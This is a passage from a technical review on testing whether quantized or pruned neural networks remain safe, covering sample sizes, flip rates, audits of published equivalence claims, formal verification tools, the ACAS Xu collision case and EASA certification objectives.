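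Engineers can also keep only frames that are far enough apart. Gottschalk and colleagues assumed that a car provides one useful frame every 1 to 10 metres. At 20 metres per second and 30 frames per second, a spacing of 10 metres means keeping one frame in 15. But no spacing suits every situation. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) reports that consecutive frames are usually similar enough for a car to skip some, but that skipping caused missed objects during sharp steering and when pedestrians were close. Counting each whole encounter as one case avoids having to choose a spacing.

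A claim about a compression procedure, rather than one compressed model, needs results from several separately produced versions. Knopov and Shvai examined a comparison of two training methods that had failed to show equivalence with two runs per method. Given how much the runs varied, a comparison of that size would show equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were equally good. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 runs per method.

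### Targeted collection

Engineers can collect rare cases faster by driving at night in places with many pedestrians, or by searching existing recordings by time and location. If 10% of the frames they collect this way show a pedestrian at night, they need about 74,000 frames for a 1-point margin, instead of 1.5 million from random footage.

This also reduces the cost of labelling. Based on Gottschalk and colleagues' figures for Germany in 2019, labelling a frame cost between €0.78 and €22.50, depending on the detail. Labelling 1.5 million random frames would therefore cost at least €1.1 million, and 74,000 targeted ones at least €57,000. If a detector only has to report whether a pedestrian is present, a frame can be a flip only when the two models disagree, so a person would have to check only about 890 of 7,420 frames with pedestrians. Engineers still need to know the total number of relevant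 frames, which they can estimate by labelling a random sample.

The method of finding test cases must not depend on either model. If engineers use the reference model to search for pedestrians at night, the set will contain only pedestrians it detected. The compressed model can then miss some of these pedestrians but cannot detect any that the reference model missed, so it will look worse than it is. If engineers search with the compressed model, that model will look better than it is, which is more dangerous. Using a thermal camera or a human observer avoids this bias, provided the search does not find only pedestrians who are easy to detect.

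A targeted set measures the loss in one condition, so to calculate the average loss on the road, engineers have to weight each condition by how often it occurs in real driving. They also have to guess correctly which conditions are dangerous. Gottschalk and colleagues kept apparently harmless frames in their estimate because automated cars have had fatal accidents in situations that people would not have considered critical. Some of the test data should therefore remain a random sample.

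Kübler and colleagues propose a different selection method, which keeps questions that are likely to flip. They ran an uncompressed language model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions whose result never changed. This cut a benchmark of about 12,000 questions almost in half and kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by the 8-bit cache. Losing the other 202 is a serious drawback for a safety test, because they are cases on which the original model was consistent. In a pedestrian detector, such cases could include people whom the original model always detected and the compressed model misses.

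### Simulation and its limits

A simulator can produce thousands of pedestrians at night, label them automatically and vary one factor at a time, such as distance or coat colour. It can also stage encounters too dangerous for a real road. If a compressed model fails in simulation, engineers have cheaply found a possible weakness that they can check with real images.

A success in simulation is harder to interpret. A million simulated images reduce the sampling error almost to zero, but only for simulated images. If the simulator does not reproduce headlight glare or real camera noise, the test will miss any rounding errors they cause.

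Engineers can check a simulator by comparing the accuracy loss on simulated images with the loss on real images of the same condition, but the precision of this comparison depends on the number of real images. With 500 real pedestrians and a flip rate of 12%, the standard error of the real loss is about 1.5 points, which is too large to confirm that the simulator is accurate to within 1 point. If engineers had enough real images to confirm it, they could test the compressed model on those images directly. Simulation can therefore extend a real test to related situations, but it cannot replace real cases when the margin is small.

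### Many conditions at once

If a compressed model has to pass a non-inferiority test in every condition, adding conditions does not increase the risk of accepting a bad model. Suppose a model's true loss exceeds the margin only at night. It can be accepted only if it passes the night test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other tests cannot raise that probability. Knopov and Shvai rely on the same principle when they combine the two halves of an equivalence test without correction.

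The cost is that good models fail more often. If a model with no true loss has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01.

To have an 80% chance of passing in all 20 conditions, a compressed model needs a 98.9% chance of passing in each. At a 12% flip rate and a 1-point margin, this raises the number of cases per condition from 7,420 to about 18,600, or about 371,000 in total. It is better to reduce testing by deciding in advance which conditions are the most dangerous, and setting strict margins only for those, than by widening every margin or dropping conditions.

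The situation reverses when engineers search many conditions for any sign of damage. If compression has done no harm and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p must be below 0.0025. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Patodiya used Holm's method when comparing 4-bit versions of four models with their most precise versions. For the smallest model, the loss had p = 0.036, which would be significant as a single test, but the correction raised p to 0.14.

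Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several benchmarks. The pooled test adds up all the flips and works best when the loss is spread evenly. The max-drop test is based on the benchmark with the strongest sign of a loss, and measures how often chance would produce a sign at least that strong. It works best when the damage is confined to one place, as it would be with a rare hazard. Fisher's method combines the separate p values and is a compromise between the other two tests.

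The choice of test mattered for one version of the 8-billion-weight model, which stores its weights in 8 bits. Its overall loss was 0.11 points, and the pooled test found no significant change (p = 0.21). But on GPQA it lost 17 correct answers and gained 4, a net loss of 1.1 points, and the max-drop test gave p = 0.014. That result could still be chance, since the researchers tested several versions of the model.

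A strict correction for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real losses easier to miss, and in a safety test a missed loss is usually the worse mistake. Engineers searching for damage can therefore use the uncorrected 5% threshold to flag suspicious conditions, then collect new cases for each. If they test 20 conditions and none is damaged, they would expect one false alarm on average. A condition that shows no sign of damage still has to pass its own non-inferiority test, because failing to detect a loss doesn't show that the loss is negligible.

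## How well supported are published claims of negligible loss?

Engineers can also use the sample-size formula to judge published evidence. Singh applied it to 17 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as its original, or almost as well. Singh preregistered the audit, fixing the rules before calculating any results.

### The audit

Seven claims came from papers that introduced compression methods, seven from companies' model cards (documents published with a model) and blogs, and three from software vendors' documentation. To qualify, a document had to state in prose or a table caption that compression made little or no difference to benchmark results. Singh later dropped one model card because its supposed quotation came from figures in a table, which left 16 claims.

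None of the 16 declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result, such as the share of accuracy retained. A measured loss of 0.2 points is not a commitment to keep the true loss below 0.2 points. Singh initially mistook each document's largest measured loss for its margin, and for ten days reported that four claims rested on too few test cases. The corrected analysis applies a margin of 2 points to every claim.

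None of the 16 released per-question results for the tests that supported the claim, although three released them for other tests. Without these results, outsiders cannot count flips or run a paired statistical test. The files would typically take up only a few megabytes.

Singh's calculation cannot be applied to five claims. The LLM.int8() paper and a Meta blog post gave no sample size and showed their main evidence only as a chart. Two pages about vLLM, a program for running language models, gave no usable baseline accuracy. The AWQ paper based its claim on a graded score for image captions, but the calculation needs answers that are either right or wrong.

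Of the other 11 claims, ten had enough test cases for a 2-point margin. The GPTQ paper was borderline, with 1,838 cases when Singh's formula required 2,010. None of the documents reported a flip rate, so Singh estimated one from similar models. The estimate for GPTQ was 13.0%, and a rate below 11.9% would have made its test large enough. But an equivalence test needs more cases than the formula gives. The GPTQ paper would need about 2,780 at the estimated flip rate, or 1,890 at the lower quartile of the estimates, so its 1,838 cases would probably be too few.

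A margin of 2 points is also loose compared with the usual accuracy-loss budgets. The table extends Singh's figures to stricter margins.

| Margin | Claims with enough test cases, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 |
| 1 point | 10 |
| 0.5 points | 6 |
| 0.1 points | 0 |

At 0.1 points, even the least demanding claim would need about 297,000 cases, and the largest test had 42,701.

The audit assesses the evidence for the claims, not whether they are true. A claim with too few test cases may still be correct, and a model with enough cases could still fail the test. The sample is also weak evidence about the field as a whole, since five of the ten adequately sized tests come from one publisher, Red Hat.

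### Equal scores, different answers

Singh took the estimated flip rates from the survey of 1,707 published comparisons. The median flip rate was 12%, about five times the median net loss of 2.2 points (counting gains and losses alike). The models came from two sources.

| Source | Comparisons | Median flip rate | Median change in accuracy | Equivalent within 2 points | Significantly different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
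| Community versions of models from about 2023 | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 points | 4.9% | 26.5% |
| Red Hat's versions of Llama-3.1 | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 points | 17.2% | 6.1% |

The newer models changed much less, but most comparisons from both sources were too small to show either equivalence or a difference. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) also found that models quantized to between 8 and 2 bits usually behaved differently even when their accuracy held.

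The factor of five depends on the size of the tests. Most comparisons cover a single subject from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 250 questions per subject. On one subject, with a 12% flip rate and no true loss, chance would typically change accuracy by about 1.5 points, an eighth of the flip rate. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, the typical change would be 0.2 points, a sixtieth of the flip rate. A larger test therefore measures the net loss more precisely, but the net loss is an even poorer guide to how many answers changed.

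### Calibration samples and scoring rules

In a separate experiment, Singh compressed four language models to 4 bits with both GPTQ and AWQ, giving both methods the same five calibration samples from one collection of text. Singh then tested the models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for eight combinations of model and test.

In five of the eight comparisons, changing only the calibration sample reversed which method did better. For Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU, GPTQ ranged from 4.7 points worse than AWQ to 1.8 points better, with a standard error of only about 0.4 points. Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where Singh used only 1,000 questions, so chance may explain some of them.

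The variation within each method matters more for an accuracy-loss budget. In all eight combinations, the best and worst calibration samples for the same method gave accuracies more than 1 point apart, and the largest gap was 6.4 points. The same model, compressed by the same method to the same number of bits, could therefore pass or fail a 1-point budget depending on the calibration sample.

Scoring rules can matter even more. Singh raised an uncompressed model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.232 to 0.566 by changing only how its answers were scored. The stricter of two standard scoring rules had marked many correct answers wrong because they contained a dollar sign. If engineers score the reference model with one rule and the compressed model with another, the difference in accuracy may come entirely from the scoring.

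### Are flips damage or noise?

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed measuring how compression changes a language model by counting flips, which are answers that change from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. They quantized chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights in six ways. Accuracy generally stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

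They also explained why gains can nearly match losses. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so rounding changes wrong answers more readily. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. Suppose a model starts with 600 right and 400 wrong answers. At those rates, it loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If about half of the 53 become right, it gains 26. The flip rate is then 5.6%, but the net loss is only 0.4 points.

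Dutta and colleagues regard flips as a sign of damage that accuracy misses, because a compressed model is meant to replace the original without users noticing. As evidence, they had GPT-4 grade the models' answers in short conversations. The score of Llama 2 70B fell from 7.43 to 7.06 with one 8-bit method and to 7.02 with a 4-bit one. But an 8-bit version of the 13-billion-weight model rose from 6.52 to 6.86, even though many of its test answers had changed. The researchers attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, which could also explain the 70B model's drops of about 0.4. All six compressed versions of the 70B model scored lower than the original, which is harder to attribute to noise, although all six were compared with the same single score for the original. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that flips are "only a warning" and may not cause visible harm.

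Kübler and colleagues reply that many flips are harmless noise, because they also saw flips when they reran an unchanged model and when they tested an 8-bit version that had lost no accuracy. They recommend testing whether losses outnumber gains instead of relying on the flip rate.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this view in *Displacement Is Not Direction*. They measured how far the output probabilities of 28 compressed versions of one language model and 41 of another had moved from those of the originals. Among versions close to the original, this distance was correlated with the number of flips (0.94 for one model and 0.55 for the other) but not significantly with benchmark scores. It predicted scores well only among heavily compressed versions, where most flips were losses. Neither the distance nor the number of flips can therefore show whether a lightly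 compressed model has improved or worsened.

### Flips in a safety-critical system

Kübler and colleagues' test measures whether a model has become worse on average, but a safety argument may also depend on which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a car's reference model misses some pedestrians in low sun, so engineers add a radar check for those conditions. A compressed model then detects ten of these pedestrians but misses ten others in dark clothes at night, where there is no radar check. The net accuracy loss is zero, but the car is more dangerous because the new errors occur where the safety argument relied on the camera.

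Dutta and colleagues' view therefore suits a safety-critical system better as a reason to investigate, although a flip rate alone is a poor reason to reject a model. Engineers should count gains and losses separately and examine each lost detection. *Positive-Congruent Training*, a 2020 paper on updating image classifiers, calls such losses negative flips. *HiFA4* (2026) also emphasises losses, arguing that gains are often lucky changes to borderline answers while losses remove a reliable ability. This overstates the difference, because many lost answers were borderline too. Losses matter in a safety case mainly because each one can invalidate a test result on which the argument relied.

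Some flips would have happened without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes subtracting the flips caused by restarting the model, changing the software that runs it or processing inputs in different groups. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of quantization, but a missed pedestrian is in the same danger whatever caused the miss. If the reference model detects a pedestrian in one run and not in the next, engineers should treat that case as unreliable in both models.

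### Do the findings apply to perception?

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) is a close counterpart to Singh's work for images, though it is an experiment rather than an audit of published claims. Rane used four software tools to convert image classifiers for other hardware and compared the classifiers' decisions on 7,854 images. Rerunning the originals or converting them at full 32-bit precision changed no decisions, and converting them to 16-bit changed at most 0.33%. Background noise is therefore a much weaker explanation for flipped decisions in these classifiers than in Kübler and colleagues' language models.

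Rane also tested 14 combinations of classifier and 8-bit conversion. Only four kept accuracy within a 1-point margin, and these four changed 2.4–4.1% of decisions. The one with the most changes, a ResNet-50, made 114 new errors and corrected 102, a flip rate of 2.8%; its other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Its net loss was 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from a 0.51-point loss to a 0.22-point gain. This result would support a claim of negligible average loss well, even though the model now fails on 114 images that it used to classify correctly.

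The choice of calibration images also affected the model's decisions. Two 8-bit versions of this ResNet-50, calibrated on different sets of 256 images, differed on 3.4% of decisions. That is nearly as many as the 4.1% on which the first version differed from the original.

Where accuracy held, most of the changed decisions were on images for which the original model had scored its top two choices almost equally. Rane used this to design a check that needs only 200 such images, chosen before conversion. Each of the 40 converted versions that changed at least 0.5% of the test decisions also changed at least one decision on these images. The check can show that a model has changed, but not whether the changes are dangerous.

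Singh's statistical method works for any perception test that scores each case right or wrong, but the flip rates measured on language models do not carry over. Object detectors need an extra step because mAP does not score each case this way. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) calls quantization "near-neutral" for most of its detectors. One 8-bit version lost 0.31 points of mAP, but engineers cannot tell from that figure how many damaged buildings it newly missed. To find out, they can record which real objects each model finds at the product's confidence threshold, then count the flips and any new false alarms.

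### A five-line reporting standard

Singh proposes that anyone claiming that a compressed model matches its original should do five things:

1. Declare a margin before the test.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the flip rate beside the net loss.
4. State the number of test cases used and the number required.
5. Release the result for each test case.

For a safety-critical model, engineers should apply these steps to each dangerous condition as well as to the average. A non-inferiority test can replace the equivalence test. The report should give losses and gains separately. If test footage is confidential, an independent assessor, rather than the public, could check the individual results.

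The standard does not explicitly require details of the calibration sample or the scoring rules, but Singh's own experiments show that either can change the result by more than a typical accuracy-loss budget. A report should therefore also include the calibration data and scoring settings, and identify the exact compressed model.

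## Can the loss be bounded for every possible input?

A compressed model can pass a test and still fail on an input that the test didn't include. A mathematical proof can bound how far the compressed model's output differs from the original's on every input in a defined region. For example, *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) compared networks that read handwritten digits with their quantized versions. Each region contained every image whose 784 pixels were all within 3 brightness levels of those in a given image. That allows up to 7⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 663 digits, which is too many for any computer to test one by one.

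### Bounded distance and identical decisions

Let f be the reference model, f′ the compressed model and X the region of inputs. One property that engineers can try to prove is that the outputs stay within a distance ε of each other:

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

If the model has several outputs, the limit applies to each of them. Researchers call this ε-equivalence. They call two models top-1 equivalent if both give their highest score to the same class for every x in X.

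Neither property implies the other. If the reference model scores "pedestrian" at 0.51 and "no pedestrian" at 0.49, a change of 0.02 in each score can reverse the decision. Conversely, a winning score can rise from 5 to 50 without changing the decision. But a distance bound of ε guarantees the same decision wherever the reference model's top score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, because compression can lower the top score by at most ε and raise any other by at most ε.

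Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, connected this lead to the model's confidence. Many classifiers convert raw scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If such a model is at least δ confident in a class, the raw score of that class leads every other by at least

ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

When the reference model is at least 90% confident, its highest raw score leads the second highest by at least 2.19. If a proof shows that compression changes no raw score by more than 1.09 anywhere in the region, the compressed model must give the same decision as the reference model on every such input there.

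### A proof by hand

An example network has one input x, between 1 and 2, and one hidden neuron h. The ReLU function, max(0, …), replaces negative values with zero. Rounding the network's two weights to whole numbers gives the compressed version.

| | Reference model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron | h = max(0, 2.1x) | h′ = max(0, 2x) |
| Output | y = 0.9h | y′ = 1h′ |

The crudest method calculates the two output ranges separately. The reference output lies between 1.89 and 3.78, and the compressed output between 2 and 4. The change y′ − y must therefore lie between 2 − 3.78 = −1.78 and 4 − 1.89 = 2.11. This bound is correct but very loose, because it allows x to be 1 in one network and 2 in the other.

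A better method follows the difference through the network. At each layer,

new error = change in weight × reference value + rounded weight × error so far.

At the hidden neuron, the error is −0.1x, which lies between −0.2 and −0.1. At the output, the weight change of 0.1 is multiplied by h, which lies between 2.1 and 4.2, so it contributes between 0.21 and 0.42. Adding the earlier error gives a change between 0.01 and 0.32.

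This range is still too wide because it combines the smallest h with the largest error, which occur at different values of x. Keeping x in the formula gives 0.1 × 2.1x − 0.1x = 0.11x, so the true change lies between 0.11 and 0.22.

Suppose the decision is safe as long as the output changes by less than 0.25. Only the last of the three calculations proves that the change stays below this limit, although all three describe the same pair of networks. A failed proof may therefore mean only that the method was too coarse. To show that the compressed model breaks the limit, engineers need a counterexample, an input for which the output changes by 0.25 or more.

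If x could also be negative, the hidden neuron would be off for some inputs and on for others, so no single formula would fit them all. Verification software then has to split the region into cases or enclose the bend in the ReLU between straight lines, which loosens the bound. With n such neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. Checking for bounded distance was already known to be coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for identical decisions, so no known method is fast for every network.

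### How far the methods reach

Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, replaced each ReLU with quadratic constraints that it always satisfies. For r = max(0, s), these include r ≥ 0, r ≥ s and r(r − s) = 0. They then used a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably, to search for the smallest error bound that follows from these constraints. The method covers both pruning and quantisation.

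They tried it on random networks with one input and up to four hidden layers of 10 neurons. For quantized networks, the average run time rose from 0.9 seconds with one layer to 88 seconds with four. The bound also became looser, typically going from about 1.5 times the actual error with one layer to 7 times with four, even at the input where it fitted best. Run time for this type of program grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of neurons. At that rate, a network with 300 neurons would take about six months.

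Zhang and colleagues' QEBVerif tracks the difference layer by layer, as in the example above. If the resulting bound is too loose, QEBVerif encodes both networks exactly in a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to a general solver. Given enough time, the solver either proves that the limit holds or finds a counterexample.

On networks with 310 to about 1,800 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, the quick first step proved 60% of the tasks, and the full procedure settled 89% within an hour each. The researchers ran only the first step on their largest network, which had 4,890 neurons. With 8-bit numbers, calculating the two networks' output ranges separately gave an average range of 226 for the change in the winning class's score. Tracking the difference between the networks directly reduced that range to 6.2. This took about four and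 a half minutes per task but proved only 27 of 150 tasks, even though the 8-bit network was slightly more accurate than the original (98.01% against 97.97%).

QEBVerif bounds only the score of the class that the reference model chose. To prove that the decision stays the same, engineers would also need to bound the scores of the other classes.

Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, built identical decisions into quantization itself. Their software works in a loop:

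1. Search for the fewest bits per layer that preserve the reference model's decisions on a stored set of inputs.
2. Use a verifier to look for a counterexample in regions around chosen samples.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the stored set and return to step 1. Otherwise, accept the quantized network.

For aircraft networks with 300 neurons and five inputs, CEG4N finished within minutes and assigned each layer 5 to 14 bits. Digit-recognition networks with at most 35 neurons took hours, and the runs timed out when all 784 pixels could vary. Every successful run finished in one round, so the verifier never found a counterexample and the experiments did not show whether the loop can repair a bad quantization.

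VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, also tracks the difference between the two networks, and it halves the input region whenever a proof fails. On pruned digit networks, it proved a bound on the distance between outputs in 352 tasks, twice as many as the leading general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN. But tracking the difference slowed down proofs that the two networks make the same decisions, because even a tiny difference can change the decision when the top two scores are nearly tied. The researchers also consider such proofs typically impossible over large regions, because pruning will change some decisions there, making the property false.

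They therefore limited the claim to inputs on which the reference model is confident. For pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved this weaker property in 77 tasks and α,β-CROWN in 18. The property does not cover borderline inputs, where compression is most likely to change a decision.

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxed the requirement differently, by bounding the error for a stated share of the inputs in a region, such as 99.99%. It treats each pruned neuron as one whose output is always zero. The largest network tested had five layers of 2,048 neurons and classified small colour photographs, in which 30 random pixels could vary. Accepting a bound for 99.99% of inputs made the range over which those pixels could vary 9–20% larger than a proof for all inputs allowed.

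This gain has a drawback for rare hazards. The 99.99% is a share of the region's volume, not of the images a camera would record, so the remaining 0.01% could contain a dangerous input that occurs often on the road.

| Method | What it bounds or preserves | Largest network | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound (2020) | Output distance | 40 hidden neurons, 1 input | 88 seconds |
| CEG4N (2022) | Decision | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Minutes |
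| QEBVerif (2022) | Winning class's score | 4,890 neurons, 784 inputs | About 5 minutes for the first step |
| SimCert (2026) | Output distance, for a share of inputs | 10,240 hidden neurons, 30 varying pixels | Not given |

The largest of these networks is tiny compared with a camera-based detector. A detector that applies 32 filters at each of 320 × 320 positions has about 3.3 million neurons in that layer alone, more than 300 times as many as SimCert's whole network. SimCert is also limited to feedforward networks and does not yet support transformers, the architecture of most language models. For now, proofs of this kind suit small controllers much better than perception models.

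### Collision avoidance in aircraft

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of the most studied of these small controllers. Every second it advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that no turn is necessary. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Julian and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to imitate an early version of the table, and together the networks are 1,000 times smaller than it. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. The system chooses which network to use based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

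Most early verification work examined single decisions, such as whether the network orders a turn when another aircraft approaches head-on. Checking single decisions cannot show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because each turn changes the next situation. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore verified the system in closed loop. Researchers have since done the same for pruned detectors on a smaller scale.

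Their assumptions favoured the system. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows every instruction immediately. An encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 18.5 km apart and counts as a collision if they come within about 150 metres horizontally at the same altitude.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

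1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those positions, speeds and headings to a grid, run the networks on each grid point, and keep the points where they would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
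4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 18.5 km apart. In the second case, the system with rounded inputs can collide.
5. Replay the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, use a finer grid.

This method rounds the networks' inputs, not their weights. It only has to run the networks, so their size hardly matters, but they must have few inputs because a grid over every pixel of a camera image would be impossibly large.

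Within about a minute, the search found collisions that also occurred without rounding. In one, a slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not escape in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

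Safety could be proved only under narrower conditions. If the protected aircraft flew at 305–366 metres per second, the system with rounded inputs avoided every collision. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. At 294 metres per second, just below that range, the original system failed to prevent a collision.

Random simulation was much more reassuring. With both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, or about 1 in 88,000. In 150 million such encounters, they saw no collisions in which the protected aircraft flew faster than 138 metres per second, although the backward search found one at 269 metres per second.

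### What the case says about average error

The collisions show that the compressed system is unsafe, but they do not show that compression is the cause, because Bak and Tran did not run the original table on the same encounters. The table might also have failed to save the slow aircraft, because the intruder came into range too late. The sudden change of advice at 180° looks more like a fault of the networks, but only replaying that encounter with the table would show whether it is.

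Bak and Tran also give no average difference between the networks and the table, so the case cannot show how small an average error can coexist with a collision. It does show why such an average would be poor evidence of safety. One of the collisions took 159 seconds to develop, during which the system made about 159 decisions. If the networks disagreed with the table on 1% of decisions, independently each time, the chance of at least one disagreement in that encounter would be

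1 − 0.99¹⁵⁹ ≈ 0.80.

Most disagreements between the networks and the table would probably be harmless, because the system can correct itself a second later. The danger depends on when they occur and whether they push the aircraft into situations where the two disagree again. An average over the table's entries doesn't measure either of these.

### Limits of a proof

A proof applies only inside its region, and the usual regions around known images cover very little of what a camera sees. In CEG4N, for example, Matos and colleagues proved that compressed networks made the same decisions as the originals around one sample per class. The accuracy of a network that classifies iris flowers still fell from 93.3% to 83.3%, because the decisions that changed were outside the verified regions.

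For ACAS Xu, engineers can define a region by distance, angle and speed that includes every encounter they care about, but nobody has a comparable definition of all images that show a pedestrian at night. A region that allows each pixel in a road image to vary by 3 brightness levels does not include the same pedestrian one step to the left, because many pixels would change by far more.

The proof must also match the arithmetic on the device. CEG4N rounds only the weights, but many chips round the activations too. In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, rounding the weights alone caused an error of at most 0.044, and rounding the activations as well raised that limit to 0.067. The smaller limit would not hold for a device that rounds both. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) describes equivalence verification as a comparison of two fixed networks, so engineers who requantize a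 model with different settings need a new proof.

A compressed model that matches its reference model also repeats the reference model's mistakes. If engineers quantized the ACAS Xu networks and proved that the advice never changed, the quantized system would still turn the aircraft back into the intruder's path, exactly as the original does. An equivalence proof can extend an existing safety argument from the reference model to the compressed model, but it cannot replace that argument.

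## What do safety standards and regulators require of a compressed model?

Engineers who compress a model for an aircraft, a car or a medical device have to convince a regulator or an assessor that it is still safe. The main rules and standards do not set a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose, so the developer has to choose one and defend it. The rules and standards differ in how directly they address compression and in how much evidence they require for each condition.

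### EASA's objectives for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most specific guidance. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists objectives for companies that want a model approved. One of them, LM-06, names pruning and quantization. The company should document any such change made after training and assess its effect on the model's behaviour or performance.

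If a change made to compress a model affects its behaviour, EASA requires engineers to return to the training stage and verify the changed model against the original requirements. If it does not, they can make the change later, when they convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer. Quantization can belong to either stage, because EASA lists the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, among the changes allowed at the later stage. The stage depends on whether the difference between the model's outputs before and after the change stays within "expected tolerances", which the company sets itself.

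The table gives the main objectives for the later stage. "Installed model" here means the version that runs on the aircraft.

| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Set requirements for the installed model, including its expected performance, its response time and the tolerances |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion or optimisation after training, and check its effect |
| IMP-06 | Verify that these changes have not harmed the properties the model must keep |
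| IMP-07 | Assess the differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer |
| IMP-08 | Score the installed model on the test data, explain any difference from the trained model and report it to the safety assessment |
| IMP-10 | Test the installed model in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog |
| IMP-12 | Confirm that the evaluation covers all pairs of operating conditions |

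None of these objectives contains a percentage. IMP-06 may be the hardest to meet, because EASA expects it to require specific verification methods such as mathematical proof. EASA acknowledges that such proofs currently work only for small regions of inputs.

IMP-12 is close to a per-condition check. Suppose an operating domain has six parameters, such as light, weather and distance, with three values each. These form 15 pairs, each with nine combinations of values, for 135 combinations in total. To support a 1-point margin at a 12% flip rate, each combination needs 7,420 cases. Each case counts towards 15 combinations, one per pair, so an evenly spread test set needs at least 9 × 7,420, or about 67,000 cases. But the objective sets no minimum number of cases per combination, so a company could cover one with a handful of images.

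EASA also addresses two problems that compression often causes. If engineers adjust the model after poor test results, they may need a new, independent test set. If a company moves an approved model to a different computer, it must repeat the assessment of optimisations and all the implementation objectives, although it can reuse its training data.

### Calculating a tolerance for a helicopter

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, turned EASA's tolerances into a calculation. They work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA. If the designer accepts errors of up to R, and the reference model's largest error is e, then compression can safely change any output by up to

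ε = R − e.

They applied the idea to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using eight measures of error. The strictest was R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. The designer required an R² of at least 0.83, and the reference model reached 0.841. They calculated that this margin allowed any output to change by up to 0.008.

| Number format | Largest change in output | Within 0.008? |
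|---|---|---|
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The tolerance of 0.008 is probably too generous. Valot and colleagues calculate the possible fall in R² as

(ε² + 2ε|b|)/V,

where b is the reference model's average error, with positive and negative errors cancelling, and V is the variance of the true values. But rounding can make errors in both directions worse. Suppose a model's errors on two cases are +0.05 and −0.05, so that b is zero, and rounding adds +0.01 to the first and −0.01 to the second. The mean squared error rises by 0.0011, while the top line of the formula allows for only 0.0001. Replacing |b| with the average size of the errors, 0.053 for this model, gives a safe bound and lowers the tolerance to about 0.003. Both integer formats that passed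 would still pass, but 16-bit floating point would be borderline.

The largest change was also measured on only 4,288 test samples, so other inputs may change more. If those samples are independent, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.07% of similar inputs exceed the tolerance. Valot and colleagues suggest stating such a probability alongside the tolerance. They ran the low-precision versions on an ordinary server and only 32-bit versions on an embedded processor.

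The designer's requirement largely determines the result. With a required R² of 0.84 instead of 0.83, the same formula would have given a tolerance of about 0.0009, and only the 16-bit integer version in the table would have passed. Valot and colleagues took the requirement as given and showed that compression had not broken it, so someone else has to show that the requirement is safe.

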